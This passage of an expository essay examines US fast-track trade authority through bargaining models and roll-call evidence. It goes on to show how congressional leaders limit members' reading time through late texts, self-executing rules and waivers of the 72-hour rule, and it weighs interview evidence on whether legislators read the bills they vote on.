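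Now suppose that one industry operates in two of the districts, and its tariff brings each of them 5 and costs each 4. The members for those districts form a majority and already know they will gain, so they have no reason to grant fast track. Likewise, in Celik and colleagues' much fuller model, Congress never grants fast track if one industry operates in a majority of districts. They also find that fast track becomes more likely as industries become more equal in size and more evenly spread, because nobody then has a strong position in the scramble. Where existing tariffs differ widely between industries, fast track may not bring free trade, since most industries may prefer the tariffs they already have.

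Susanne Lohmann and Sharyn O'Halloran had proposed a related explanation in a 1994 article on divided government and US trade policy. As Conconi and colleagues summarise it, legislators hand trade policy to the president to avoid getting trapped in inefficient *logrolling*, the trading of votes for each other's projects. Under this explanation, Congress would be protecting itself from its own members, and any reassurance to trading partners would be a side effect.

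A later paper by Celik and colleagues, *Fast-Track Authority*, includes the foreign side again and studies the *hold-up problem*, in which one party to a bargain spends money it can't recover and the other can then demand better terms. When a small economy negotiates with the United States, its businesses may begin investing before ratification, for example by improving their products for American customers. In the line example, such investments might lower the partner's minimum from 4 to 3, because walking away would now waste them. Congress could then amend the text to 3 and still get its deal. The partner would have been better off never starting the talks, so its government might want a promise of no amendments before its firms spend anything.

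### Voting for a negotiator

In *Fast-Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (2012), Conconi and colleagues argue that legislators who vote on fast track are in effect choosing who will represent the country in trade negotiations.

The version of the model in their 2007 paper has two large countries with similar economies. The foreign executive fully controls that country's trade policy. At home, some districts depend more on industries that compete with imports, some on exports, and the rest are neutral, with the same mix as the country as a whole. The president cares about the whole country, while each legislator cares about one district. Congress votes on fast track, the two executives negotiate, Congress approves or amends the result, and the president can veto it.

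If Congress refuses fast track, the president and the foreign government know that its majority will rewrite anything it dislikes, so they agree on a deal the majority will accept without amendment. The result is the same as if the foreign government had negotiated with that majority directly.

A member from an import-competing district generally prefers to keep the threat to amend. A member from an export district wants foreign tariffs to come down, but she may also prefer to keep the threat and leave the bargaining to protectionist colleagues, who are harder to please and can extract larger concessions. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. It applies Schelling's point, which Putnam also uses, that tied hands can strengthen a bargainer. The strategy fails when her colleagues are so protectionist that the deal they would get is worse for her than the president's.

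The model therefore supports one half of the commitment argument and undermines the other. Unless export districts hold a majority, the foreign country prefers to negotiate under fast track because it gets better terms, partly at the home country's expense. Conconi and colleagues give two reasons why Congress might still be wise to give up its power to amend. If the foreign legislature also kept that power, both countries could be tempted to leave the bargaining to protectionists, and both would end up worse off. And if there are other countries to trade with, a partner can make a deal with one of them instead. In a summary on VoxEU, an economics website, they quote the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's warning that without fast track "we are going to lose out in the race for bilaterals".

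### What the votes show

The 2012 article covers every vote on fast track since 1974. The 2007 paper gives estimates from 3,068 votes that individual members cast between 1974 and 2002, leaving out a 1973 House vote for lack of data. To measure a constituency's interests, Conconi and colleagues divided its jobs in export industries by its jobs in import-competing industries, then divided the result by the same ratio for the whole country. A score of 1 matches the national ratio, and a higher score means the constituency depends more on exports. The table gives their estimates from a regression that includes all four characteristics and controls for differences between states and years.

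| Characteristic | Change in the probability of a vote for fast track |
|---|---|
| Export score higher by 1 | +5.3 percentage points |
| Senator, not House member | +7.3 |
| Democrat, not another party | –28.8 |
| Same party as the president | –1.3 (not statistically significant) |

The export effect is in the direction the model predicts, and it remained after adding jobs in services or using only the votes on bills that dealt with fast track alone. But the effect is modest. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.83, so a typical difference between constituencies shifts the probability by about 4 percentage points, while party shifts it by almost 29. Support also fell over the period, after allowing for the other factors.

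These estimates do not prove that members voted strategically. A legislator who simply likes trade when her district exports, and dislikes it when her district competes with imports, would vote in much the same way. Members from neutral districts provide a better test. When no group has a majority, the model predicts that these members become less willing to grant fast track as their share of Congress grows, because any coalition they form with import-competing districts becomes less protectionist and therefore more attractive to them as a negotiator.

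Conconi and colleagues found this pattern in 849 votes by neutral members. The pattern is surprising, and the simpler explanation does not predict it. The evidence is weaker than the number of votes suggests, though, because the neutral share changes only from year to year and the sample contains just seven years with votes. Support for fast track was also declining over those years. The regression includes a steady downward trend to allow for this, but with only seven years it is hard to separate one gradual change from another.

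Members vote on fast track only when somebody brings it to the floor. In November 1997 President Bill Clinton agreed to put off a House vote after the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, reportedly found it between 5 and 25 votes short. The sample therefore leaves out some of the occasions when opposition was strongest. The regressions also explain only how members voted, not whether foreign governments made better offers once fast track was in place, as the commitment argument claims.

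### Deals without fast track

Governments have signed trade deals with the United States even without a promise that Congress would vote on them unamended. Congress approved the agreement with Jordan outside fast track, and presidents have made many narrower deals without asking Congress for a vote.

Those narrower deals are weak counterexamples, because a president who uses existing powers does not need Congress to change the law, so Congress has nothing to amend. They do show that much trade diplomacy does not need fast track. The commitment argument applies to agreements that require new legislation, and the agreement with Jordan is the only exception among free trade agreements in about half a century. It passed both chambers by voice vote, which suggests that few members wanted to fight over it.

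Chile is the case usually cited on the other side. It completed its agreement in 2003, soon after Congress renewed fast track, and not during the lapse from 1994 to 2002. Conconi and colleagues cite this timing as support for their model, but a Congress that refuses fast track is probably less friendly to trade in general, so Chile may have been waiting for a more favorable Congress as much as for fast track. With so few lapses to compare, the two explanations are hard to separate. The promise is also less firm than the theory requires, since the House withdrew fast track from the Colombia agreement in 2008.

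### What the models assume about knowing the text

In Conconi and colleagues' model, a trade agreement consists of two numbers, the home tariff and the foreign tariff. Every legislator knows both and exactly how they would affect her district. Putnam allows for negotiators' ignorance of politics in the other country, and reports that the officials at Bonn were usually wrong about it. He mentions complexity only in a footnote, quoting the political scientist Gilbert Winham's remark that it "can strengthen the hand of a negotiator" against the negotiator's own organisation.

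Suppose the legislator in the line example misjudges the text by 2 points, so that a text at 7 looks to her like 5. The drafter can now submit 7, the result he wanted. She votes for it, believing it is a point better for her than no deal. In fact it is a point worse, because it leaves her 4 points from her ideal and no deal would have left her 3. The limit of 5 does not protect her, because the text appears to be within it.

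The same mistake does less harm if she can amend. She would move the text to what she thinks is 3 but is really 5, the partner would accept it, and she would end up 2 points from her ideal. Under an up-or-down vote, the drafter has already pushed the text as far as she will tolerate, so any further error in his favour leaves her worse off than with no agreement.

An error in the opposite direction can help her. If she thinks every text is 2 points worse than it is, she rejects a text at 6 because it looks like 8 to her. A drafter who knows this has to submit 4, which is the best deal available to her. If he doesn't know it, he submits 6 and the agreement fails. So a suspicious legislature can get better terms than a well-informed one, but it risks losing deals that it would have liked.

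The drafter has an interest in which way the errors go, and he also supplies much of the description that members rely on, including the list of changes to US law. The economic report, however, comes from the International Trade Commission.

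## Long bills, short deadlines and rules that require reading time

Under fast track, Congress has the final text of a trade agreement for at least 30 days before the implementing bill arrives. Members sometimes get less than a day to read much longer domestic bills. At about 10:30 p.m. on 12 February 2009, House and Senate negotiators filed the final version of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus bill, which had 1,100 pages and 175,000 words. House debate began about 13 hours later, and the House had passed the bill by 3 p.m. the next day, with only seven Democrats voting against it.

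These times come from James Curry's doctoral dissertation, *Information Control* (2011), which is based on interviews and on records of important House bills. Curry, a political scientist, argues that House leaders regularly use this kind of haste and gain power over other members by controlling what they can learn about a bill and when. He made the same case in his book *Legislating in the Dark* (2015). According to the publisher's summary, the stimulus passed 28 hours after its final text appeared, but by the dissertation's times the House voted within 17 hours.

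### How leaders assemble an omnibus bill

Many omnibus bills begin as separate bills on separate subjects. For example, Congress funds the government through a set of regular appropriations bills each year, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) describes how the House came to combine several of them into a "minibus" so that it could consider them together.

In the House, leaders can combine bills in the Rules Committee after the other committees have finished. For most major bills, this committee writes a *special rule*, a resolution that sets the length of the debate and the amendments members may offer. The committee can also supply a new text. The House now commonly starts its debate from a "Rules Committee print" instead of the version the subject committee approved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House*. Many prints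 repeat the subject committee's language, but some revise it significantly. In 2006, Republican leaders used the Rules Committee to build an estate tax bill out of several tax measures, none of which had received much committee attention, and brought it to the floor four hours later.

A special rule can also amend a bill without a separate vote on the amendment. When members adopt a *self-executing rule*, they also adopt the changes written into it. The U.S. House Rules Committee uses such rules for minor corrections, but also for "the complete redrafting of the legislation", according to *House Report 118-979*, the committee's account of its work in 2023 and 2024. Curry found that fewer than 6 per cent of special rules had a self-executing provision in 1989–90, compared with nearly a third in 2007–08. A former leadership aide told him that Lee Hamilton, a former chair of the Foreign Affairs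 Committee, used to describe taking a ten-page bill to the Rules Committee and getting 30 pages back.

A bill can grow again in a conference committee, and members must accept or reject the committee's version as it stands. The stimulus grew by more than 60,000 words in the roughly two weeks between the House's first vote and the conference version.

Under one kind of special rule, the House votes on several bills separately, and its clerk then combines those that pass into a single bill for the Senate. This lets leaders bundle the bills while House members still take a recorded position on each one.

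### Why leaders join bills together

Bundling can produce a majority for measures that would fail separately. Suppose each of three measures is worth 10 to a different third of the districts and costs every other district 4. On its own, each measure would lose by two to one. Combined in one bill, they bring every district 10 and cost it 8, so every district gains and every member votes yes.

If the cost is 6 instead of 4, joining all three measures would leave every district 2 worse off, so leaders join only two. The districts that benefit from those two each gain 10 and lose 6, while the remaining third each lose 12. The bill passes by two to one even though the country as a whole loses. This is close to the scramble for tariffs that Celik and colleagues thought fast track might prevent, except that here the leaders choose who is left out. Since a bad package can also win a majority, a member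 has to know what each part would cost her district, and each added part makes that harder to work out.

Leaders can also attach a measure to a bill that members feel unable to reject. In the agenda-setter model, a legislator accepts more when the consequences of refusing are worse for her. If Congress rejects a spending bill at the deadline, parts of the government may have to stop work, so members who dislike one of its clauses have a strong reason to vote yes anyway. The CLOUD Act became law as part of such a bill.

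Deadlines help to explain why the text appears so late. Negotiators have reason to hold back their last concessions until the other side is running out of time, so bargaining tends to finish just before the deadline even if nobody wants to hide anything. Staff then have to turn the deal into legal language, and some committees vote before they have done so. Members of the Senate Finance Committee vote on "conceptual amendments", summaries of what they intend, and staff draft the wording afterwards, as Wolfensberger explained in 2009 in *Members of Congress Catch 72-Hour Bug From Constituents*. Senator Jim Bunning proposed that the committee put the final language of its health care bill online 72 hours before voting on it, but the committee rejected his motion by 12 votes to 11. It agreed instead to post a cost estimate and a plain-English explanation. The explanation would be easier to read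 than the bill, but readers would have to trust the people who wrote it.

### Timing and length as sources of power

Curry interviewed 30 current and former members of Congress and staff. He found many of them by asking each person to suggest others, so they are not a random sample. They described how leaders restrict information at two stages.

Before a committee meets to amend a bill, the chair's staff write a draft and show it to other members' offices, often only the day before. Those offices' staff could usually read the draft in the committee's office and take notes, but could not take it away. Each copy carried the name of the office it was meant for, so the committee would know who had removed one. In 2007–08 the Appropriations Committee's rules promised members a draft three days ahead and the Budget Committee's rules six hours ahead, while the Agriculture and Judiciary committees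 set no minimum.

An aide described to Curry how this could affect a member with an amendment. After an oil spill, a committee was due to consider a bill on natural resources. The committee's rules called for a draft 48 hours before the meeting and for amendments 24 hours before. The draft arrived 15 hours before the meeting, after the deadline for amendments had passed. The aide's office had an amendment ready, but the new draft made it obsolete. The office sent a revised version within two hours, but committee staff replied that they did not have time to work through it.

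Once a bill reaches the floor, party leaders can shorten the time before debate, change the text through a self-executing rule, or schedule many bills at once. In its first days in January 2007, the new Democratic majority passed a series of bills it had promised in the campaign. Members knew the general aims of these bills, but a small group of leaders had written the details. In other years, leaders leave major bills until just before a recess, when members want to go home with something to show voters.

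The interviewees disagreed about motives. One member said that leaders "aren't doing this to pull one over on the members" but because every bill contains something to oppose and passes more easily when fewer people have looked for it. A former leadership aide was blunter, saying that some haste was "done to make sure people don't have too much time to look at it". Both explanations imply that leaders expect more reading to produce more opposition.

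To test whether leaders do this systematically, Curry collected about 275 important bills that the House considered between 2001 and 2008. The House reserves some of its lowest bill numbers for the Speaker, who uses them for the party's main proposals. Curry counted a bill as a priority if it covered the same subject as one of those proposals. The table shows the averages for priority bills and for the rest.

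| | Priority bills | Other bills |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between the last committee's report and floor debate | 127 | 228 |
| Share changed by a self-executing rule | 34.8% | 19.7% |
| Length in words | 35,831 | 23,395 |
| Major policy topics covered | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The priority bills were longer, and members had less time with them. Curry estimated how quickly bills came to the floor, allowing for how close the vote was, whether the bill dealt with spending, and other differences. At any given moment, a waiting priority bill was 69 per cent more likely to come up for debate than other waiting bills. Bills on subjects that attracted heavy lobbying also came up sooner. Those on subjects that featured often in *New York Times* editorials tended to wait longer, though the evidence is weaker. The link between priority bills and self-executing rules weakened once he allowed for other factors, and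 a close vote better predicted the use of such a rule.

Curry also measured priority by the subjects that presidents raised in State of the Union addresses. When one party held both the House and the presidency, the average wait was 39 hours for bills on those subjects and 260 hours for other bills. This is the largest gap in his data, but it disappeared in the fuller analysis, where bills on those subjects had a shorter wait only when the president's opponents controlled the House. Curry suggests that House leaders may have been rushing the president's proposals to a vote to reject them.

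A simpler explanation for some of these results is that leaders move faster on bills they care about, and members' ignorance is a side effect. The lobbying result fits Curry's account better, since a leader who worries about lobbyists gains by keeping the text from them. But heavily lobbied bills may be the ones leaders consider urgent. The interviews are the only direct evidence of intention, and they suggest that leaders often, but not always, keep members uninformed on purpose.

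The averages also show that reading time is not always the problem. At 200 words a minute, a typical priority bill would take about three hours to read, and the average wait was more than five days. Many members could have read such a bill if they had done nothing else, but they faced many bills at once. Some waits were also much shorter than the average. In 2008 Democratic leaders brought a dense 100-page bill on energy taxes to the floor two minutes after it became available. Curry left out conference reports, so his figures do not cover final texts like that of the stimulus.

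### How long a long bill takes to read

Readings aloud in the Senate show how long some bills take to read. Clerks are supposed to read certain texts aloud, and senators normally agree to skip this, but a single senator can object. In March 2021 Ron Johnson, a Republican who opposed a Democratic COVID-19 relief package, insisted on a full reading. The clerks took 10 hours, 43 minutes and 9 seconds to read 628 pages, according to NBC San Diego's *GOP Sen. Johnson delays COVID relief bill*. In June 2025 the Democrats forced a reading of a 940-page Republican tax and spending bill. The clerks took almost 16 hours, reading in 30-minute shifts from 11:08 p.m. on Saturday until 3:03 p.m. on Sunday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate clerks complete marathon reading of 940-page 'one big, beautiful bill'*.

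Both readings went at about 59 pages an hour. At that speed, reading the 1,100 pages of the 2009 stimulus aloud would take almost 19 hours, but members had only 13 before the debate. Wolfensberger reports that Representative Greg Walden complained that House members had 16.5 hours to read a 1,428-page climate bill, which would take about 24 hours to read aloud.

Page counts make bills sound longer than they are, though, because legislative pages hold few words. The stimulus had about 160 words to a page, so it would fill roughly 500 ordinary book pages. Silent reading can also be faster. Curry estimated that reading the stimulus would take about 14.5 hours at 200 words a minute, the average for college students who expect a multiple-choice test. He notes that reading for deeper understanding can be as slow as 138 words a minute, which would take about 21 hours.

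All these estimates are longer than the 13 hours available, which included a night. John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House, told the chamber that not one member had read the bill, and Curry agrees that none could have. But the shortest estimate is only an hour and a half over the limit, so a fast reader who skimmed might have finished. Ten aides could also have divided the pages and finished in about two hours, though an aide who read one part might have missed a definition in another part that changed its meaning.

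Members who had followed the bill could have saved time by reading only the new text, if somebody had marked it. The 60,000 words added since the first House vote would take about five hours to read at 200 words a minute. House rules adopted in 2023 directed officials to continue work that would let all House staff make "comparative prints", which compare two versions of a legal text. Such a print could be more useful than a few extra hours with an unmarked bill.

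Estimates based on reading speed give only the minimum time needed, since a reader also has to look up the other laws that a bill amends. In a passage reproduced in LegBranch's *Is the House of Representatives Legislating In the Dark?*, Curry writes that reading a bill is "far from enough", because most members lack the technical knowledge to understand its consequences. He adds that party leaders control a growing share of congressional staff.

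Neither Senate reading did much to inform senators. Axios' *Hours-long reading of 628-page COVID relief bill delays Senate debate* (2021) reports that the first ended at 2:04 a.m. on a Friday, with the Senate due back at 9 a.m. PBS's *Senate reads full text of Trump's budget bill* (2025), an Associated Press report, treats the second as a way for the minority to delay a bill it could not stop. The delay gave aides and journalists another night with the text, but a rule postponing the vote would have done the same without requiring clerks to read the bill aloud.

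### The House's 72-hour rule

The House has had waiting periods of this kind for decades. Until 2019, committee reports and conference reports had to be available for three days, not counting weekends unless the House was in session. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025) points out that three days could be much less than 72 hours. If a text appeared on Monday evening, the House could debate it on Wednesday morning.

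In 2019 the House replaced this with a requirement of 72 full hours, and weekends now count. The change doubles the wait in the Monday example but slightly shortens it for a text that appears on a Friday evening, which the House can now debate on Monday evening instead of Tuesday morning. Leaders who want less scrutiny can therefore let much of the period fall on a weekend, though staff willing to work through it still get the full 72 hours.

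A simple majority of the House can waive the 72-hour rule. The Rules Committee first proposes a special rule that removes the usual one-day wait for another special rule. If the House adopts it, members can take up the second rule on the day the committee proposes it, and that rule waives the 72 hours for the bill. This lets the House debate and pass a bill on the day its text appears, as long as the committee made the first rule available before that day's session.

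A "day" can also be very short, because a new *legislative day* starts whenever the House adjourns and meets again. On 23 June 2016 the Rules Committee presented a special rule for a spending measure at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned at 1:34, reconvened at 2:30 and took up the rule at 2:33, so the one-day wait lasted 70 minutes.

Wolfensberger wrote in 2009 that the Rules Committee "routinely" waived the old three-day rule. Curry found that special rules almost always waived it with a standard sentence that blocks nearly every procedural objection to considering a bill. The Congressional Research Service explains how the House waives the 72-hour rule but does not count how often it does so. A count might mislead. If the House uses the standard sentence for bills that have been public for weeks as well as for bills that appeared overnight, the number of waivers is a poor measure of how long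 members had to read them. Curry's measure, the hours between the committee's report and the debate, is more useful, but his data end a decade before the new rule.

The House passes many bills without a special rule by *suspension of the rules*, which sets aside the waiting period and other requirements but needs a two-thirds majority. In 2021–22 this procedure covered 783 of the 1,106 measures that received floor action, or 71 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of these were minor, such as bills naming federal buildings. But in 2023–24 the House also used it for some major spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules*. The majority party usually needs votes from the other side to reach two-thirds, which offers some protection but doesn't give anyone more time to read.

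Since 2021, the 72 hours can begin when a draft appears online, even before a member introduces it, and they do not restart if leaders later change the text through a self-executing rule. A bill could therefore satisfy the rule while containing important language that members had seen for only a day. In 2025 the Republican majority promised to wait until the third calendar day before taking up a special rule that would add a "major amendment" in this way. This promise is a party protocol, not a House rule, and the majority said that exceptions would be rare.

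In 2009 two representatives, the Democrat Brian Baird and the Republican John Culberson, proposed a stricter rule that would have required all bills to be online for 72 hours unless a two-thirds vote waived the requirement. It would still have exempted complete replacements of a bill by the majority's leaders, which Wolfensberger said they were using more and more. When he wrote, supporters had 182 of the 218 signatures needed to force the proposal out of the Rules Committee, and only six came from Democrats, who then held the majority. Many Democrats who wanted to show sympathy instead signed a letter asking their leaders to "strive" for 72 hours.

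Both parties have taken both sides on mandatory review periods. Boehner wrote in 2009 that such a period was "an idea whose time has come". The Sunlight Foundation's *Congress should honor its commitments to transparency* (2017) quoted him against the Republican-controlled House, which was rushing a health care bill to a vote. Because the minority is usually the side that wants more time, a rule that the majority can waive helps least when members most want it.

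Extra time also helps less if members cannot change what they find. In 2023–24 the Rules Committee issued 115 closed rules, 83 that allowed only the amendments it selected, one that was more permissive, and none that were fully open. In 2025 it banned amendments on about 84 per cent of the measures it sent to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills*. A member who finds a bad clause in one of these bills is in nearly the same position as a senator voting under fast track, but she may have had much less time to find it. Her main options are to persuade the leaders to rewrite the clause or to join enough colleagues to defeat the special rule. The House rejected six of the 67 special rules it received in 2023–24.

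In 2023 the House also tried to limit bundling by requiring sponsors to state the "single subject" of each bill they introduced. But sponsors can describe a subject broadly, and they make the statement when they introduce the bill, before leaders combine texts. In 2023 and 2024, the Rules Committee's 67 special rules covered 182 bills and resolutions, so members often cast one vote on the terms for considering several unrelated measures. One rule, which the House rejected in April 2024, covered foreign surveillance, the extent of American customs waters, and resolutions on immigration and Gaza.

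### California's constitutional rule

In November 2016 California voters approved Proposition 54, a constitutional amendment that legislators cannot waive so easily. It forbids the legislature to pass a bill until the text has been in print and online for 72 hours, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 54, Public Display of Legislative Bills Prior to Vote (2016)*. Its main target was "gut and amend", in which lawmakers stripped out the contents of a bill that had already cleared earlier stages and inserted something new. KPBS's *Election 2016 FAQ Proposition 54 Public Display* (2016) says the majority party did this when it wanted to act on a bill after a legislative deadline had passed. Californians called the results "mushroom bills" because they sprang up overnight.

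Kevin de León, who led the state Senate, said that in its first year the rule stopped his bill to require all of California's electricity to come from renewable sources. In an interview quoted in the Pacific Research Institute's *Prop. 54 Tames Wild Late Nights at the State Capitol*, he complained that the rule had "taken away a lot of the creativity" of last-minute negotiations. Charles Munger Jr., who had spent nearly $11 million on the campaign for Proposition 54, regarded this as a success, arguing that a bill that cannot survive three days of public review is probably a bad one, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *What a difference three days makes*.

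De León and Munger both had reasons to emphasise the rule's power, since De León could blame it for a defeat and Munger could claim that his money had been well spent. A bill with a secure majority could have gone into print three days earlier, so the renewable energy bill may have lacked the votes or needed a deal that its supporters had not yet made. If it needed a deal, the rule did what Munger wanted, but the rule would also stop a good compromise reached too late. One bill isn't enough to tell whether the rule stops bad late deals more often than good ones.

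California's 72-hour rule moved the deadline for writing bills earlier but did not end the rush of votes at the close of a session. *Chart of 72-Hour Bills in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2024) observes that there is always a list of bills subject to the rule on the final day. Legislators still vote on many bills at once, but other people have had three days to find problems and warn them.

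Critics also found gaps in the rule. Mindy Romero, who directed a civic engagement project at the University of California, Davis, objected that it applied only to the final vote, not to the earlier vote in the house where a bill began, according to CapRadio's *Experts Say Prop 54 Offered Transparency But Should Apply To More Votes* (2017). Members of that house could still approve a new text with little notice, though they would get three days with the final version if the other house changed it. CalMatters' *Bail reform bill stretches the 72-hour notice law*, a 2018 column, argued that legislators had already found a way to stretch the rule for a bill on bail.

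## What legislators read, and how they vote without reading

A rule like California's gives legislators three days with a final text but doesn't require them to read it. Curry's dissertation opens by quoting Representative John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, who said in the documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*, "We don't read most of the bills." Most members rely on *cue-taking*, deciding how to vote by following a trusted colleague, party leader, staff member or outside group. How well this works depends on whom they follow and whether anyone along the way has read the text.

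### Forty-nine interviews

In *Don't Be Silly* (2013), the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones reports what 49 insiders at the US Congress, the British Parliament and the Scottish Parliament told him about reading bills. He interviewed nearly all of them in the summer and autumn of 2009, when Americans were arguing about whether Congress had read the health care bill. Nineteen were legislators, 18 were journalists, and the other 12 were congressional staff, bill drafters and officials.

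Jones asked the legislators, "Do you have time to read all bills before you vote on them?" and asked everyone else whether legislators had the time.

| | Westminster | Scottish Parliament | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual output of laws | 20–50 acts a year | 10–20 acts a year | A couple of hundred or more a session |
| People interviewed | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Legislators among them | 10 | 7 | 2 |
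| Answers counted on reading | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Said there is not enough time to read all bills | 14 | 9 | 9 |

Of 40 people, 32 said that legislators lack the time to read bills. One of them, a congressional chief of staff, said that any member who claimed to read every bill before it reached the floor "is lying right to your face". A British MP said he would "defy anyone to read all the bills", and thought he was ahead of many colleagues because he read the ones that interested him. A journalist at Westminster guessed that most British legislators would "probably read the title".

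These numbers are less informative about reading than they seem, because Jones asked about *all* bills. A member who studied every major bill but skipped the ones that name federal buildings would have to answer no, as would a member who had never opened a bill. The interviews show that almost nobody reads every bill, but not whether a typical member reads half of the important ones or none.

The figure for Congress is the weakest of the three, although it looks the most decisive. Only two of the 18 people in that group were members of Congress, so at least eight of the ten answers came from staff and journalists describing legislators' habits. One of the two members said most legislators "rarely read the entirety of a bill". The other, a former judge, said he read as much as he could about every bill and tried to look below the surface. Reading *about* a bill is different from reading it,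 though people easily confuse the two in conversation, as his answer shows.

Interviewees may also not have been fully candid. Jones did not name them, which made it easier to be frank, but a legislator who doesn't read bills would probably rather blame a lack of time than admit a lack of interest. Jones's wording made that excuse easy to give by asking about time.

### Time or interest

Jones reasons that if members of the Scottish Parliament cannot read every bill, members of Congress certainly can't. But by his figures, the Scottish Parliament passes only 10 to 20 acts a year, fewer than two a month. Members also have a few hundred pieces of secondary legislation, committees and constituents to deal with, but it is hard to believe that nobody could find time to read two bills a month. Nine of 14 people nonetheless said there wasn't time. The Scottish share is lower than Westminster's,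 but the difference could easily be chance. If opinion in the two places were the same, random samples of this size would show a gap at least this large in this direction about one time in seven.

Curry's data, which cover about 275 important bills over eight years, or about 34 a year, allow a similar calculation for the US House. If every bill had been as long as his average priority bill, reading them all once at 200 words a minute would take a little over 100 hours a year, or two hours a week, which a member could manage. She would still have read only one version of each bill and none of the laws it amended, and the bills would not arrive evenly spaced. But the calculation suggests that when members say they have no time to read, they usually mean that other things are a better use of their time.

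Jones's interviewees gave several reasons why legislators leave bills unread. One member of the House of Lords said that reading a particular piece of legislation, on subjects he knew nothing about, would be "a travesty, in terms of the use of my time". Another thought that his colleagues could understand the bills and that it was "a question of time and interest". A Conservative member of the Scottish Parliament said that some legislation was "worthy, but dull". A magazine journalist in Edinburgh said that reading was barely worth the effort "when the whips have already told them how they're going to vote". Whips are the party managers who tell members how to vote.

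The journalist's explanation is the most damaging, because extra reading time does nothing for members whose votes are already settled.

### Do they understand what they vote on?

Jones also asked whether most legislators fully understand the bills before them and, if not, why. Of the ten answers he counted at Westminster, five were that legislators usually do not, and three were that they do only some of the time. One MP said that legislators understand bills fully some of the time, but not all the time, and "most of the time, a little".

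Jones gives no counts for the Scottish Parliament or Congress. Most of the Scottish insiders thought members had a good understanding of bills, and the congressional insiders seemed somewhat more positive than the British ones. But the evidence for Congress is thin, and it would be odd if the legislature that passes the most law understood its bills best. Jones quotes one congresswoman, who said members understood some issues better than others, and one staff member, who thought her own boss understood bills pretty well. American journalists were less sure. One suspected that members did not have a good understanding, and another said many members don't need to understand a bill "until they go on a TV show".

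Two of the Scottish answers conflict. An official of the Scottish Parliament said that by the final debate, which all 129 members can join, he was often surprised by how well members knew the bill, including those who had not sat on the committee that examined it. A bill drafter said that members did not understand bills at all: "The dangerous ones are the ones that think they do." Both could be right. The official was listening to debates, and a member can debate a policy well if she knows what a bill is for, whom it affects and why people object to it. The drafter was thinking about what the words would do once they became law. A member who debates the policy well may still not understand the legal effect of the wording, and so may miss a clause with an unintended effect.

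A Westminster journalist defended voting on unread bills, saying that "you don't have to read it to understand it" because the media and lobby groups pick out the issues that matter. This is largely true of the issues they pick out, but members can miss others. Another journalist said that members generally know what they are voting for, but seem ignorant when the media later find small provisions they had not known about.

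### A senator who read the agreement

Interviews record what people say about reading, but proof that a legislator read a long text before voting on it is rarer. The best-documented example here is Hank Brown, a Republican senator from Colorado, who read the agreement that created the World Trade Organization.

In 1994 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who was campaigning against the agreement, offered to give $10,000 to the chosen charity of any member of Congress who had read all 540 pages and could correctly answer ten questions about them. Nobody had accepted when the Texas Observer (1994) reported the offer in October. On 30 November, the day before the Senate voted, Brown spoke on the agreement and put a set of questions and answers into the official record. The Congressional Record's index entry *Brown, Hank (a Senator from Colorado)* lists them under "GATT/World Trade Organization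 challenge". GATT was the existing trade agreement that the WTO would absorb. That heading suggests that this was Nader's test.

Other senators treated Brown as somebody who knew the text. In the next day's debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Uruguay Round Agreements Act* (1994), Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who led the opposition, credited Brown with pointing out how far the agreement opened the American market. Hollings added that it did nothing to open the closed markets of the Pacific rim. Later, on another point, he told the chamber, "Senator Brown read the agreement." Hollings was taking a cue from Brown and using Brown's reading to give weight to the case against the bill.

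Reading the agreement may have turned Brown against it, but his case alone can't establish that. Public Citizen's *Final Senate Vote on 1993 Fast Track* records that he voted for the 1993 extension of fast track that made the vote on the agreement possible, and by December 1994 the opposition was quoting him. But a vote for fast track is a vote to decide on an agreement by a deadline, and a senator can consistently support that and dislike the agreement that results. Brown may also have had doubts before he read the agreement, since a senator with doubts has more reason to read it than one who is content.

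Not everyone who studied the text opposed it. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who supported the agreement, told the Senate that he had reviewed it carefully and that some senators had read "every word in it", though he didn't name them.

Brown's reading did not prevent a dispute over one of his figures. In his speech on 30 November he said that the American share of the WTO's costs could be as high as 25 per cent. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired the Finance Committee, then entered the current share in the record, which was 14.6 per cent. The next day Brown thanked him and explained that he had assumed a change to the formula that the United Nations used, which is based on each country's share of the world economy, and that the American share of the world economy was 23 per cent. The dispute was about how the WTO would divide its costs in future, and Moynihan, who had expert staff, had the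 better figure. Moynihan called Brown "meticulous in these matters".

Nader's offer had an advantage over Jones's interviews as a measure of reading, because it tested what members knew instead of asking them. But a senator who had read and supported the agreement had little to gain from a public test set by its most famous opponent, and a wrong answer would have made news. The lack of takers in October is therefore weak evidence that nobody had read the text.

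### From 22,000 pages to five minutes

Jones thinks members can reasonably leave most bills unread, and that people who worry about this should worry more about where members get their cues. Readers can use his interviews and the 1994 debate to trace a cue from the text to the vote.

A small number of people read a bill at the start. At Westminster these are the ministers responsible for it, the members of the committee that examines it and a few others whom one journalist called "the key people". In Congress they are mainly staff. One legislative director told Jones that reading the bills was "predominantly staff's job", although he was aware of every bill up for a vote on a given day. To support the point that members employ specialists to read and write legislation, Jones also cites a survey of congressional drafters that Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman published in 2013.

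The people who read a bill then write summaries for those who will not. A Conservative MP told Jones that he would "read the briefing on the bill" and talk to colleagues on his party's front bench who knew the subject better. The Scottish official said that members who had not studied a bill knew that their party's spokesperson had done so, and that the spokesperson represented their views. Lobbyists, research institutes and campaign groups also produce summaries, and journalists report the parts that look controversial.

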